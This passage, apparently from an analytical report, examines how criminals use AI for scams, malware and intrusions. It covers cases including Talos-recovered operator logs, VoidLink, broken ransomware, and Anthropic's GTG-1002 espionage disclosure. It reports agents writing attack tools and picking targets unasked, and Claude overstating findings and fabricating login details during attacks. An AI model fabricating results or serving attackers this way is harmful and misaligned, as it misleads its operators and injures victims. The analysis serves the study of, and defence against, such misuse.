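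Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying a provider for automated use of its models. This is surprising, because *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of AI persuasion, found that a 15-minute debate with a model cost less than half a cent. Using reported pay in scams and influence operations, it estimated the model was 28 to 147 times as cost-effective as human labour.

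Gressel and colleagues give no figures for the insiders' claim, so nobody can check it directly. A romance scam does use far more text than a debate, since the conversation lasts for weeks and the model needs some record of what came before. When a syndicate uses forced labour and pays its workers almost nothing, writing and reviewing both cost very little, and the provider's bill becomes a much larger share of the total. But the syndicate still has to recruit, house and guard these people, and insiders comparing wages with a provider's prices may have left those costs out. Prices have also fallen since the interviews, which has probably made the claim less true.

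A later case suggests that AI can raise each worker's output without removing the worker. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press report from a joint investigation with the television programme FRONTLINE, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. Using software built on American AI models, he chatted with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift, while supervisors with electric batons patrolled the desks. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. Even working around the clock, he would have had less than a minute for each person. Most probably received little more than a greeting, but he can't have reviewed many of the messages carefully.

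### An AI chat partner without a reviewer

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could build trust without anyone approving its messages. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, both of whom the researchers had described as people. One was a trained member of university staff. The other was software that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages and OpenAI's GPT-4o for supporting tasks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

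The volunteers reported more trust in the AI partner, and 46% installed the app it suggested, compared with 18% for the human partner. The trust result is fairly convincing for so small a group. The difference in installations is less convincing because it amounts to 10 people against 4. The paper calls it significant, but it would be significant in an exact statistical test only if everyone who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some volunteers may also have found one app more appealing.

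The human partners had only six hours' training, and the researchers acknowledge that experienced scammers would probably do better. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI can keep up a friendly conversation for a week, but it provides little evidence of how many strangers an AI system could draw into one.

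It also gives some idea of how much unreviewed mistakes matter in this kind of chat. The software forgot one volunteer's name and introduced itself twice, but an apology for being forgetful was enough to smooth things over. Friendly conversation can survive mistakes that would ruin a forged document, so paying someone to check every message would have gained the operator little at this stage.

### The tasks that stayed with people

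Syndicates kept the final stage for senior staff. Once a victim trusted the worker, the worker handed the account to a specialist, who persuaded the victim to invest. By the researchers' count, 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers of this kind. The specialists had to improvise, judge the victim's mood and respond to doubts. Senior staff also ran the fake investment platforms and laundered the money. Earlier in the scam, teams used what the workers had learned about targets to decide which ones were worth pursuing.

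Insiders said these final tasks were too important to delegate to software. Automating them would also save little labour, because the last stage is short, while one mistake could waste weeks of work and lose a payment of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep this stage even as AI takes over the earlier conversations. Their trial can't show whether an AI system could do it, because participants were asked to install a free app, which is a much smaller step than handing over their savings.

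## Fixing generated code

One wrong line of code can stop a program from running, or let it run and do the wrong thing, so operators who use AI to produce software have a lot of correcting to do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers, like ordinary users, use AI models most often for research and troubleshooting.

### The repair cycle

Correcting code usually takes several rounds. The operator says what they want, the AI system writes a program, and something fails. The operator describes the failure, the system changes the program, and the operator tries it again. The change may fix the fault, miss it, or fix it and break something else.

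How well an AI system repairs its code depends partly on what the operator can report about the failure. Suppose a gardening club's secretary has an AI system build an online sign-up form, and several members complain that it won't accept them. She can report the symptom, that the form fails for some people. Dozens of faults could cause that, so the system has to investigate or guess, and a wrong guess may alter a part of the form that was working. A member who can program reads the code and finds that it rejects any surname with an apostrophe. With this diagnosis, the member can specify what to change and then test the repair by entering such a surname.

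Someone also has to notice the fault. People complain when a form turns them away, but if it silently loses every tenth sign-up, the secretary would notice only if she knew roughly how many people to expect.

Much of the work of fixing code can go into faults that earlier repairs introduced. Suppose each repair fixes its target but has a probability q of introducing another fault that someone notices. Each original fault then takes 1/(1 − q) repairs on average, and a share q of all repairs goes to faults introduced by earlier ones. If q is 0.5, each original fault takes an average of two repairs. If q is 0.8, it takes five, four of which fix faults introduced by earlier repairs.

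An operator using a chat assistant has to run the program and paste any error message into the conversation, because the assistant sees only what the operator gives it. An agent can run the program, read the error and try again without being told. The agents in the puzzle experiment described earlier rarely managed to fix an error this way. Some agents in recovered session logs retried constantly, with mixed results.

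### The logs that Talos recovered

The most detailed public account of operators repairing code is an August 2026 study of recovered logs by Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group. The logs came from computers running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* adds that the operators had exposed them online by accident. Talos found three main kinds of activity: writing malware, running criminal campaigns on a larger scale, and looking for flaws in other people's software.

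Talos calls its collection significant but doesn't say how many logs or operators it contains, and it chose cases to cover the range of what it found. The cases therefore show how repairs can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Talos also judged each operator's skill largely from what they typed and what they left on their machines. This is reasonable evidence, though someone who types a lazy request may be more skilled than the request suggests.

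### A novice with traffic-flooding tools

One operator wanted tools for a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with internet traffic from many devices until it stops responding. They knew what they wanted to build, but their questions to the model showed that they barely understood how the code worked.

The model produced a basic version of the tools. The operator then complained that the devices meant to send the traffic weren't connecting properly and that the program file was too large for the server. Anyone who tried to use the tools would have noticed both faults, whatever their skill. The operator reported them as symptoms and asked for changes in very basic terms, at one point telling the model to take out a part they didn't want.

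By then the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model objected more strongly as the real purpose became clearer. It had already delivered the basic tools, but the operator couldn't repair or extend them alone, and so had to try to persuade the model again for each further change. Talos thought the operator could start making money from attacks if the model complied, which suggests that the tools still needed work. The log does not record a successful attack.

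The case fits *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, which Flores, Huq and colleagues wrote for the security company Trend Micro. They concluded that generated malicious code is a starting point and that finishing it takes technical expertise. A program that mostly works can be of little use to someone who depends on the model to fix every remaining fault.

### The bulk mailer

Five long sessions show how another operator, who knew his business much better, built and ran a platform for sending bulk email. He had tens of millions of old address records and wanted to know which addresses still worked, so the platform sent a real message to each address and recorded whether it arrived. He maintained that the recipients were former users of his own website, but Talos concluded that they were not.

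He left nearly all the engineering to the AI system. He often named only the result he wanted, sometimes in as few words as "u do it", and expected the system to inspect the server, choose a method, make the changes and check them. When something broke, he often just told it to "figure out what is exactly wrong".

However, he was good at noticing faults. He repeatedly questioned delivery figures that looked wrong, including a report that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered. This was hard to believe because the addresses were old, and he was sending the messages to find out which ones were dead. Noticing the problem took knowledge of email. Talos rated him an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator with novice-to-intermediate programming skills.

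But he couldn't trace a bad figure to its cause, and the platform stayed faulty. Throughout the recorded period, Google's figures showed that 0.0% of his messages passed a standard check that mail providers use to confirm who sent an email. Gmail eventually began limiting how much of his mail it accepted. The platform also queued far more mail than it could deliver, and its control pages loaded endlessly or crashed.

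The mailer spent a substantial share of the sessions repairing problems that the AI system's earlier changes had introduced. Talos gives no figure, so we can't estimate q for this project, but it was clearly well above zero. At one point he asked the system to reconstruct the order of events and "who changed what and when". He had evidently lost track of the changes, and since he showed little interest in reading the code, he had no independent way to reconstruct them.

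A capable programmer in a hurry might also type "u do it", so the short requests alone are weak evidence about his ability. The sender check is better evidence, because a capable programmer would probably not have left such a basic fault in place for the whole period. Still, the platform did send mail, and Talos judged that AI had greatly expanded what he could do in practice.

### The tester who asked how to run the code

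The third case is harder to classify as misuse. In 64 sessions, a speaker of Brazilian Portuguese tested the security of shopping, health care and other websites. Companies hire people to do this, and some evidence suggests the work was legitimate, including test spreadsheets and a report in a security company's name. But the operator acknowledged that one server did not belong to the application they were testing, and passwords were still tried against it in later sessions.

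The AI system issued more than 500 commands. It chose and ran tools, interpreted the responses, wrote code, fixed failures and drafted a report on the weaknesses it found. The operator understood the general idea behind many common attacks but repeatedly asked how to run the code the system had written, and needed explanations of basics such as cookies.

An operator who can't start a program can hardly describe how it fails. This mattered less here than it did for the novice, because the AI system could run much of the code itself and see the errors directly. In one episode, it turned a demonstration into a reusable password-guessing tool, fixed its memory use, and monitored it while it ran. The log shows about 1.9 million attempts and no successful login.

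Talos doesn't report that this tool was faulty. But someone who can't read the code would struggle to tell a broken tool from a working one that was never given the right password, since both produce the same result. The agent had taken over fixing visible errors, but the operator still couldn't judge a failure that came without an error message.

Operators and AI systems divided the work similarly in other logs. A Turkish-speaking operator, who ran a network of hijacked computers that mined cryptocurrency, reported that a login was returning an error and asked whether they hadn't already set up automatic renewal. The AI system then connected to the server and diagnosed the problem. Talos found no direct evidence that AI had built the mining tools. A Chinese-speaking operator's assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions in two sessions. It found a way to watch private camera recordings,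 but when the operator asked it to take over a server, it changed its approach repeatedly and finally recorded that it had failed.

### VoidLink and the experienced developer

Talos concluded that an operator's skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. The best-documented example of a skilled developer is the one behind VoidLink, a large set of programs for keeping hidden, long-term access to Linux servers, especially cloud servers. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that an AI system had written almost all of it, probably under the direction of one person. The security company had first attributed it to a coordinated team working over several months, but revised that view after the developer accidentally exposed source code and planning documents on a server.

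This developer began by giving an AI coding assistant called TRAE some design notes and a small existing program, and having it draw up a plan. The earliest planning document, dated 27 November 2025, divided the work among three imaginary teams. It came with coding rules and a schedule of short stages, and other documents described the features and what each had to do to count as finished. An agent then apparently wrote the code stage by stage. By 4 December, VoidLink worked and had grown to more than 88,000 lines.

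Check Point contrasts the 30 weeks of engineering scheduled in the documents with the single week the project took. That speed is remarkable on its own, but the comparison is less informative than it looks, because an AI system wrote the schedule and nobody measured how long three human teams would have needed.

Check Point also gave the planning documents to the same coding tool and had it build the first stages again. The new code resembled VoidLink's in structure and content, which supports the view that the detailed plan strongly shaped the result. The plan also helps to explain why the project differed from the bulk mailer's. VoidLink's developer had a written description of what each part should do and working code from each stage to return to if a later one went wrong, whereas the bulk mailer had to ask the AI system what had happened.

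How closely the developer reviewed the code is in dispute. In its first account, Check Point said this way of working leaves the developer to do the testing, join the parts together and refine the plan. By March, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) described the developer as "directing, reviewing, and refining" while the agent did the actual work. But Check Point never had the developer's full conversation with the assistant, so it partly inferred this description from how such projects usually run.

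Downing examined the finished program for the security firm Ontinue and came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *VoidLink*. The program's start-up messages are numbered in phases up to eight, but there is no phase seven, and two different functions share the number five. Debugging messages were still in the program, although professional malware developers normally strip them out. Downing took this as a sign of minimal human review.

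The program was too large for the developer to have checked it carefully line by line, which supports Downing on one point. To read 88,000 lines in a week of 12-hour days, the developer would have had to read more than 1,000 lines an hour and do nothing else.

They could still have tested the code, and there is good evidence that they tested at least one part of it. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* describes a separate leak containing the history of the component that hides VoidLink from a server's administrators. Elastic attributes this leak to the same Chinese-speaking developer. The component went through at least four generations, with ten successive versions of one piece and six of another. Comments in the code list numbered fixes for security, compatibility and stability, and compiled copies for particular systems show that somebody had built the code and tried it out.

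An experienced developer with a detailed plan therefore still needed many rounds of repair. The ten versions could reflect persistent trouble with a hard problem, and the leak doesn't show who diagnosed each fault. But the developer appears to have put much more effort into making the program work than into tidying its messages, which would explain both Elastic's numbered fixes and Downing's misnumbered phases.

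### Faults that went out unnoticed

Some faults do an operator little harm. A French-speaking operator in the Talos study used AI to build tools that collected passwords and other secrets from vulnerable websites. The tools contained wrong labels, duplicated code and features that didn't work as advertised, but they still gathered information from 54 systems from a list of 9,180 targets. A tool can miss most of its targets and still be worth running when there are thousands of them and a failed attempt takes almost no effort.

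A fault may also affect only the accuracy of a program's comments. In early 2026, IBM's security researchers found a program, which they named Slopoly, on a server that a ransomware group had broken into. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* calls it "mediocre at best". Its comments describe it as polymorphic, meaning able to change its own code to avoid recognition, but it can't do this. It also contains an unused function. Neither fault stopped it from maintaining the group's access to the server for more than a week.

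Ransomware leaves less room for error. It encrypts a victim's files, and the gang demands payment for the means to decrypt them. If decryption doesn't work, the gang can offer only a promise not to publish stolen data.

Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift* reports that researchers at the security company Halcyon found a coding error in the ransomware used by Sicarii, an operation that appeared in December 2025. The program discards the key needed to unlock the files, so neither the victim nor the gang can restore them. Halcyon advised victims not to pay.

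Such a program appears to work when it runs, because the files do become unreadable. Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026), published before the Halcyon findings, examined the program in some detail and described its ransomware functions as credible, but did not mention the error. Check Point may have had a different version, or its specialists may also have missed the fault.

Sicarii's operator told Check Point that the gang had attacked three to six victims in about a month and that all had paid. If that were true, the gang would have had several chances to learn that its decryption failed. Check Point had reason to doubt the claim, since the operator also called the gang's first publicly named victim "just a test".

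A second operation, VECT, had a similar fault on a larger scale. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) found that the ransomware permanently destroys any file larger than 128 kilobytes, including most of the documents, databases and backups that a company would pay to recover. The fault was in the versions for three kinds of computer system and in an earlier release, so nobody had corrected it since the first known attacks. The program's encryption speed setting also has no effect, and its text logo is garbled.

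VECT's ransom note offers to decrypt up to four small files as proof that recovery is possible. VECT can still restore only files below the size limit. A victim who accepted the offer could therefore see a successful demonstration and pay for files that cannot be recovered.

The break-even calculation for reviewing drafts treats each missed fault as a loss to the operator, but when ransomware is broken, the loss falls first on the victim. The gang loses money only once word spreads that paying is useless, which may be one reason a fault this serious survived from one version of VECT to the next.

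### Who wrote the faulty code

It is tempting to blame AI for all of these faults, but the evidence that AI wrote the code varies a great deal.

| Program | Evidence of AI authorship | Investigators' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk-mail platform | Logs of the AI system writing and changing it | Certain |
| VoidLink | Leaked plans from the AI tool, which match the code | Almost entirely AI-written |
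| Code for the attack that Google stopped | Style, including an invented severity score | High confidence that AI helped |
| Slopoly | Style, comments and an unused function | Likely |
| Sicarii | None reported by Computer Weekly | "Moderate confidence" that the developers may have used AI |
| VECT | An unusual list of countries to avoid | One of two theories |

The first two would probably count as confirmed by the standards of the public ledger of AI attacks, and the next two as strong. Sicarii and VECT would count as suspected at most, so the two programs with the most damaging faults have the weakest evidence of AI authorship.

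Halcyon is especially cautious about Sicarii, saying with moderate confidence that the developers "may have used" AI tools, which "could have contributed" to the error. The operator told Check Point that AI had helped to build the gang's website, but said that other members wrote the ransomware. There were also many signs of inexperience. For example, one account had uploaded about 250 files to a public malware-scanning service, along with source code. Most of the files were apparently versions of Sicarii or programs for loading it. An inexperienced developer might well rely on AI, but might also lose the key without using it.

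Check Point's suspicion that AI was used in VECT came from the list of countries where the program refuses to run, not from the encryption fault. The list includes Ukraine, which most ransomware gangs removed from such lists after Russia's invasion. Check Point suggested that either an AI model had reproduced an outdated list or the developers had reused old code. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Ransomware accidentally destroys all files larger than 128KB, preventing decryption* described the code as "likely partly vibe coded with AI" or taken from an old code base. (Vibe coding means having AI write software from plain-language requests while paying little attention to the code.) Nothing in Check Point's analysis makes the AI explanation more likely than the reuse of old code.

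The pace of development is another uncertain clue. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, examined FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe was partly written by AI. Its developer produced at least seven builds in six days in January 2025. Unit 42 thinks this pace suggests AI assistance, but a programmer making small changes to one program could probably match it without AI.

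FunkSec accounted for most of the AI-linked malware that Unit 42 found in actual use. Only 12 of 405 samples turned up on Unit 42 customers' computers, and most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware that used an AI product's name. These figures don't measure how often AI-written malware fails, because many of the samples were never intended for an attack and the records from customers' computers end in June 2025, before any of the other programs discussed here appeared.

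Careful editing removes the usual marks of AI authorship, so the known cases probably make AI-written code look worse than it is. Investigators can also overlook the marks that remain. VoidLink's finished program had several, but Check Point initially missed their significance and learned of the AI's role only from the leaked files. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code* dates Downing's analysis to 9 February 2026, nearly three weeks after Check Point had revealed what to look for. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI involvement is often invisible in finished malware.

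## Checking what AI agents report

An operator can read a whole article before publishing it, or run a program to test it. But an agent does much of its work out of sight, often on other people's computers, so the operator has to rely on its report. The bulk mailer had to rely on such a report for his delivery figures, and he had reason to doubt them only because he knew the address list.

### Judging a report of work

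Suppose a gardening club's secretary has an agent tidy up the membership list. It reports that it found new email addresses for 12 members, a council grant the club could apply for, and no duplicate entries. If it made up an address, her next message to that member will probably bounce. The grant may be real, but the club may already know about it, and she would have to ask the treasurer to find out. Missed duplicates are the hardest to catch because nothing in the report points to them. To find them, she would have to go through the list herself, which is the work she gave the agent.

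Many agents stop at certain points and wait for the operator's approval. At these approval points, the operator can verify what the agent has reported or just read the summary and say yes. The number of approval points in an attack therefore shows how often a person could have stopped the agent, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that person checked whether the reports were true.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

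Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best-known account of approval points in a real attack. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

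People chose the targets and built the framework, a program that divided each attack into tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and took a lot of human work. Once it was built, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

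The AI then did most of the technical work, from surveying the target's systems to sorting stolen data by its value as intelligence. It also kept detailed records, so that operators could resume an attack after a break or hand it to a colleague.

The agent waited for a person's approval before escalating an attack. Operators decided whether to go from surveying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen login details to get further into the network, and, at the end, which data to take and keep. Klein also described an earlier review, in which a person looked over the list of systems the AI had found before it tested them for weaknesses.

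In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic estimates that humans made decisions at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The word "campaign" is ambiguous. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, takes it to mean the whole operation, and so counts only four to six human interventions in total. But in the full report, operators start "campaigns" by entering a target, which suggests four to six decisions per target. For 30 targets that would be 120 to 180 decisions, though the true number was probably lower because most of the attacks never reached the later approval points.

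Some of these decisions were very brief. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a news summary, operators would tell the agent whether to continue, or remark that something didn't look right. Such a remark shows that somebody was reading critically. But asking an agent whether it is sure is a weak check, because the answer comes from the same system that may have made the mistake.

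### Passwords that did not work

Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the attacks. Claude claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic concluded that the operators had to validate every claimed result carefully, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

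An operator can find out that a password is false by trying it, which takes little time, though the failed login may alert the target's defenders. The overstated discoveries are harder to catch. To recognise that a "secret" document is already public, someone has to know the subject or search for the document, and a group that skipped this step could have passed worthless material on to whoever had ordered the operation. Anything the agent missed would not have appeared in its reports, and Anthropic's account doesn't cover omissions.

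It is unclear who did this careful validation. In the report's examples, described below, a person spent only minutes reviewing hours of the AI's work. That is enough time to read a summary and perhaps look into one doubtful claim, but hardly enough to check everything. According to the report, the AI did some of the testing, such as trying stolen login details on the target's systems. Other false claims may have been discovered only when the next step failed, and some may never have been discovered. Anthropic doesn't say how many results were false or how many of those the operators caught.

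### Minutes of review for hours of work

Anthropic published two timed examples. In one, the AI surveyed a target, found a weakness and broke in after a person reviewed its findings and approved the break-in. In the other, it extracted and sorted the contents of a database, and a person approved what to take. The last two columns below show the person's share of the total time, assuming the AI did nothing during the review.

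| Example | AI's time | Person's time | Person's share, lowest | Person's share, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 0.8% | 14% |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1.4% | 14% |

The lowest shares come from pairing the AI's longest time with the person's shortest, and the highest come from the reverse. If longer jobs also took longer to review, the person's share was between about 3% and 5%. If every decision took between 2 and 20 minutes, as in these examples, the four to six decisions per target would have taken between 8 minutes and 2 hours.

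Anthropic also estimates that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort, which is higher than most of the range for clock time. One reason is that the timings cover only the reviews in two kinds of task. They leave out choosing targets and anything the operators did on machines that Anthropic couldn't see.

Another reason is that an hour of the AI's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Klein thought the operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. If one person and an AI system replaced ten people, that person did a tenth of the work by the old standard, even if reviews took only 4% of the clock time. This agrees with the lower end of Anthropic's estimate but only weakly confirms it, because both figures are rough and come from the same company.

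The estimate of effort also has problems. Anthropic says that the AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. The figures add up to 100%, so they are probably one estimate described in two ways. But total effort also includes the strategic decisions, which people made, so the AI's share of the total must have been somewhat smaller than its share of the tactical work. The estimate probably also leaves out the work of building the framework, since Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of activity during the attacks. Including that work would make the human share higher still.

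The description of the 80 to 90% figure has also changed. The Anthropic post gives it as a share of "the campaign". Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified about the attack at a congressional hearing in December 2025, and IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports his figure as a share of the human tasks that an effective attack requires. These are different quantities, because an agent can take thousands of small steps that no human team would have bothered with, which raises its share of the steps without replacing any human labour.

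The value of a human decision depends on what would have happened without it, so neither the time nor the effort it took shows how much it mattered. The secretary's call to the caretaker took a minute or two, but without it every member who trusted the newsletter would have arrived an hour early. To judge the operators' decisions in GTG-1002, we would need to know how often they rejected the agent's recommendations, which Anthropic did not publish, and whether they were right to. If they approved everything, the approval points did little except slow the attacks down, but if they rejected half, the few minutes they spent deciding may have determined whether an attack succeeded.

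### The dispute over autonomy

Security researchers disagreed sharply about the report. According to CyberScoop, the British cybersecurity researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, calling the report "a marketing stunt".

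Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these indicators of compromise privately with technology companies and other partners. That would help the partners protect themselves, but outsiders still can't test the claim about autonomy. The indicators wouldn't settle that claim anyway, because traces in a victim's network seldom show whether a person or an agent chose the next step. The relevant evidence is in Anthropic's own records. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for information closer to this. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but said that nobody outside knew where the model had hallucinated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the outputs were.

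Others doubted that the AI did as much of the work as Anthropic claimed. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the operation looked like "a hybrid model", with the AI coordinating the work under human direction. She found it hard to accept that the AI did 90% of the work, because it is difficult to link the stages of a complex attack without human validation and people had to correct made-up login details. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but probably overstated.

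Mitrokotsa's description is close to Anthropic's own. In Anthropic's report, people approved each major escalation, and Klein told CyberScoop that this was why the company had not called the attack fully automatic. The headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the published facts better than Anthropic's description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". CyberScoop overstates the human role when it describes "constant human validation and review". It bases this on a diagram with at least four points at which a person checks the AI's work, which is too few over many hours to count as constant.

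The main evidence for a high degree of autonomy is speed. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's post originally gave the rate as thousands per second, which the company corrected the next day, but Lee's account of the hearing still gives the original figure.) Nobody can individually approve several actions a second, so the AI must have been working without step-by-step approval during these bursts. The speed doesn't show how closely people reviewed the results afterwards.

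Klein mentioned that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and was apparently idle on a Chinese holiday. He offered this as a minor clue to the group's nationality, but it also suggests that the agents didn't run for long without someone at work, since a fully autonomous system wouldn't need to stop for weekends. The timed examples, with runs of one to six hours between decisions, fit into an office day.

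Mitrokotsa thought that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve efficiencies similar to the AI's, and the group did rely mostly on freely available security tools. Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, suggested that the agent had replaced the person who would normally operate such tools, so defenders face nothing new but have less time to respond. If he is right, the change was in how much human labour an attack needs. Ordinary scripts can run a sequence of tools, but they can't read an unfamiliar database and judge which parts are worth stealing.

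The small number of successes is harder to interpret, because the targets included some well-defended organisations and nobody knows how many of them a human team would have broken into in the same time. The news summary nevertheless presents the small number as evidence against newly dangerous capabilities.

### An extortion campaign with an AI adviser

Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as an escalation from a criminal case it had disclosed three months earlier, in which it said humans were still "very much in the loop". Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes that earlier case, in which one person used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin,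 although the report elsewhere describes some demands as exceeding $500,000.

The operator gave Claude Code written instructions with preferred methods and a way of ranking targets. The agent then helped during live break-ins and helped repair tools that failed. It also made decisions that sound more like a manager's than an assistant's, helping to determine which data to take and using victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. It then wrote a ransom note for each victim.

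The extortionist therefore left more of the decision about what to steal to the AI than the GTG-1002 operators, who kept the final say over which data left a victim's network. The extortionist apparently intervened more often, but the GTG-1002 operators kept the most important decisions for themselves, so neither campaign was clearly more autonomous overall. Anthropic says people were more involved in the extortion campaign, but this is hard to test because it doesn't report how many times they intervened.

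Anthropic's account of the extortion campaign doesn't mention fabricated results. There were probably some, given how often they turned up in GTG-1002 a few months later. They could have weakened the extortion, because the ransom notes quoted exact financial figures and staff numbers, which the victims' executives could compare with their own records. A wrong figure would give them a reason to doubt that the thief had the data at all. Anthropic doesn't say whether the operator checked the notes before victims saw them, or whether anyone paid.

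### The intrusion into Mexican government agencies

Researchers have counted the human requests in a later attack. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found an unknown attacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible material and used them to reconstruct a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* says the attacks affected nine agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and the stolen data included 195 million identities with tax records. It describes the attackers as a small group, while Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* describes a lone hacker.

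According to Hackread, Gambit counted 1,088 human requests, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. That is an average of about five commands per request and 32 requests per session. Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to the agencies' computers.

This share isn't far below the 80 to 90% for GTG-1002, but the human involvement looks very different. The Mexican attacker made about 120 requests per agency, compared with four to six decisions per target in the GTG-1002 campaign. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Gambit counted every request, while Anthropic counted only critical decisions. Some of the requests were probably also replies to Claude, which questioned or refused some instructions throughout the attacks. Still, the gap is probably too large for counting methods alone to explain. The share of commands that an AI system runs is evidently a poor guide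 to how closely a person supervises it.

Check Point used the Mexican case as an example of AI taking over hands-on work from attackers. Mousicos (2026), summarising Check Point's findings in *AI*, goes further and says that AI is "in charge of running whole operations". The Mexican case involved one human request for every five commands, which fits Check Point's narrower claim about hands-on work but not Mousicos's description.

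The attackers also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. It produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 servers, and they gave these reports to Claude. In Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit's Curtis Simpson says that the AI's reports specified which internal systems the operator should attack next and which login details to use. OpenAI said that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. Both statements can be true if OpenAI was referring to only some of the requests.

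Spending two minutes reading each report would have taken nearly 87 hours, or about two and a half hours per recorded session. That was possible over two and a half months, but no published evidence shows that anybody did it. If nobody read a report before passing it on, the second model worked from any mistakes the first had made, and the first sign of trouble may have been a failed command.

The AI also influenced the attackers' choice of targets. Simpson said they asked Claude where else they could find government identities, and he inferred that they had not planned all the break-ins in advance. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, gives a clearer example from the attack on the water utility in Monterrey. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack, most of them AI-written scripts. The operator had asked Claude to survey the utility's office network.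 Without being asked to look for industrial equipment, Claude picked out a server that appeared to connect to the systems controlling water and drainage, and judged it an important target. It then tried to log in and failed. Dragos found no sign that the attackers ever reached the control systems.

Claude had identified the server correctly, but Dragos saw no evidence that the operator knew enough about industrial systems to confirm this. An operator without that knowledge could check whether a login worked, but had to rely on the agent for what the server was and why it mattered. In GTG-1002, people chose the targets and then seldom intervened. The Mexican attacker gave instructions constantly but still let the AI propose targets.

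Some of the alleged victims dispute that they were breached. Claims Journal reports that Mexico's electoral institute had found no unauthorised access in recent months and that the state of Jalisco denied a breach. An institution can miss a break-in or prefer not to admit one. But Gambit worked from material the attacker left behind, much of it written by AI systems, which may have fabricated claims of success. Investigators, like the operator, therefore have to check what the AI reported against the victims' own systems. Dragos, which was assisting Gambit, confirmed a serious breach of the water utility's office network, but its analysis covers only that victim.

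## How much skill the operator needs

In the attack on Monterrey's water utility, Claude supplied expert judgement to an operator who may have lacked that expertise. Cases like this support the claim that AI replaces the operator's expertise. Many investigators believe nearly the opposite, that how much an operator gets out of AI depends on their expertise.

The disagreement is partly about what "skill" means, because the word covers several abilities. To get a good result, someone has to ask for something useful, notice when the output is wrong, and repair it. The bulk mailer, for example, noticed impossible delivery figures but couldn't repair the code behind them. AI could replace one of these abilities without reducing the operator's need for another.

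### Attackers with little apparent skill

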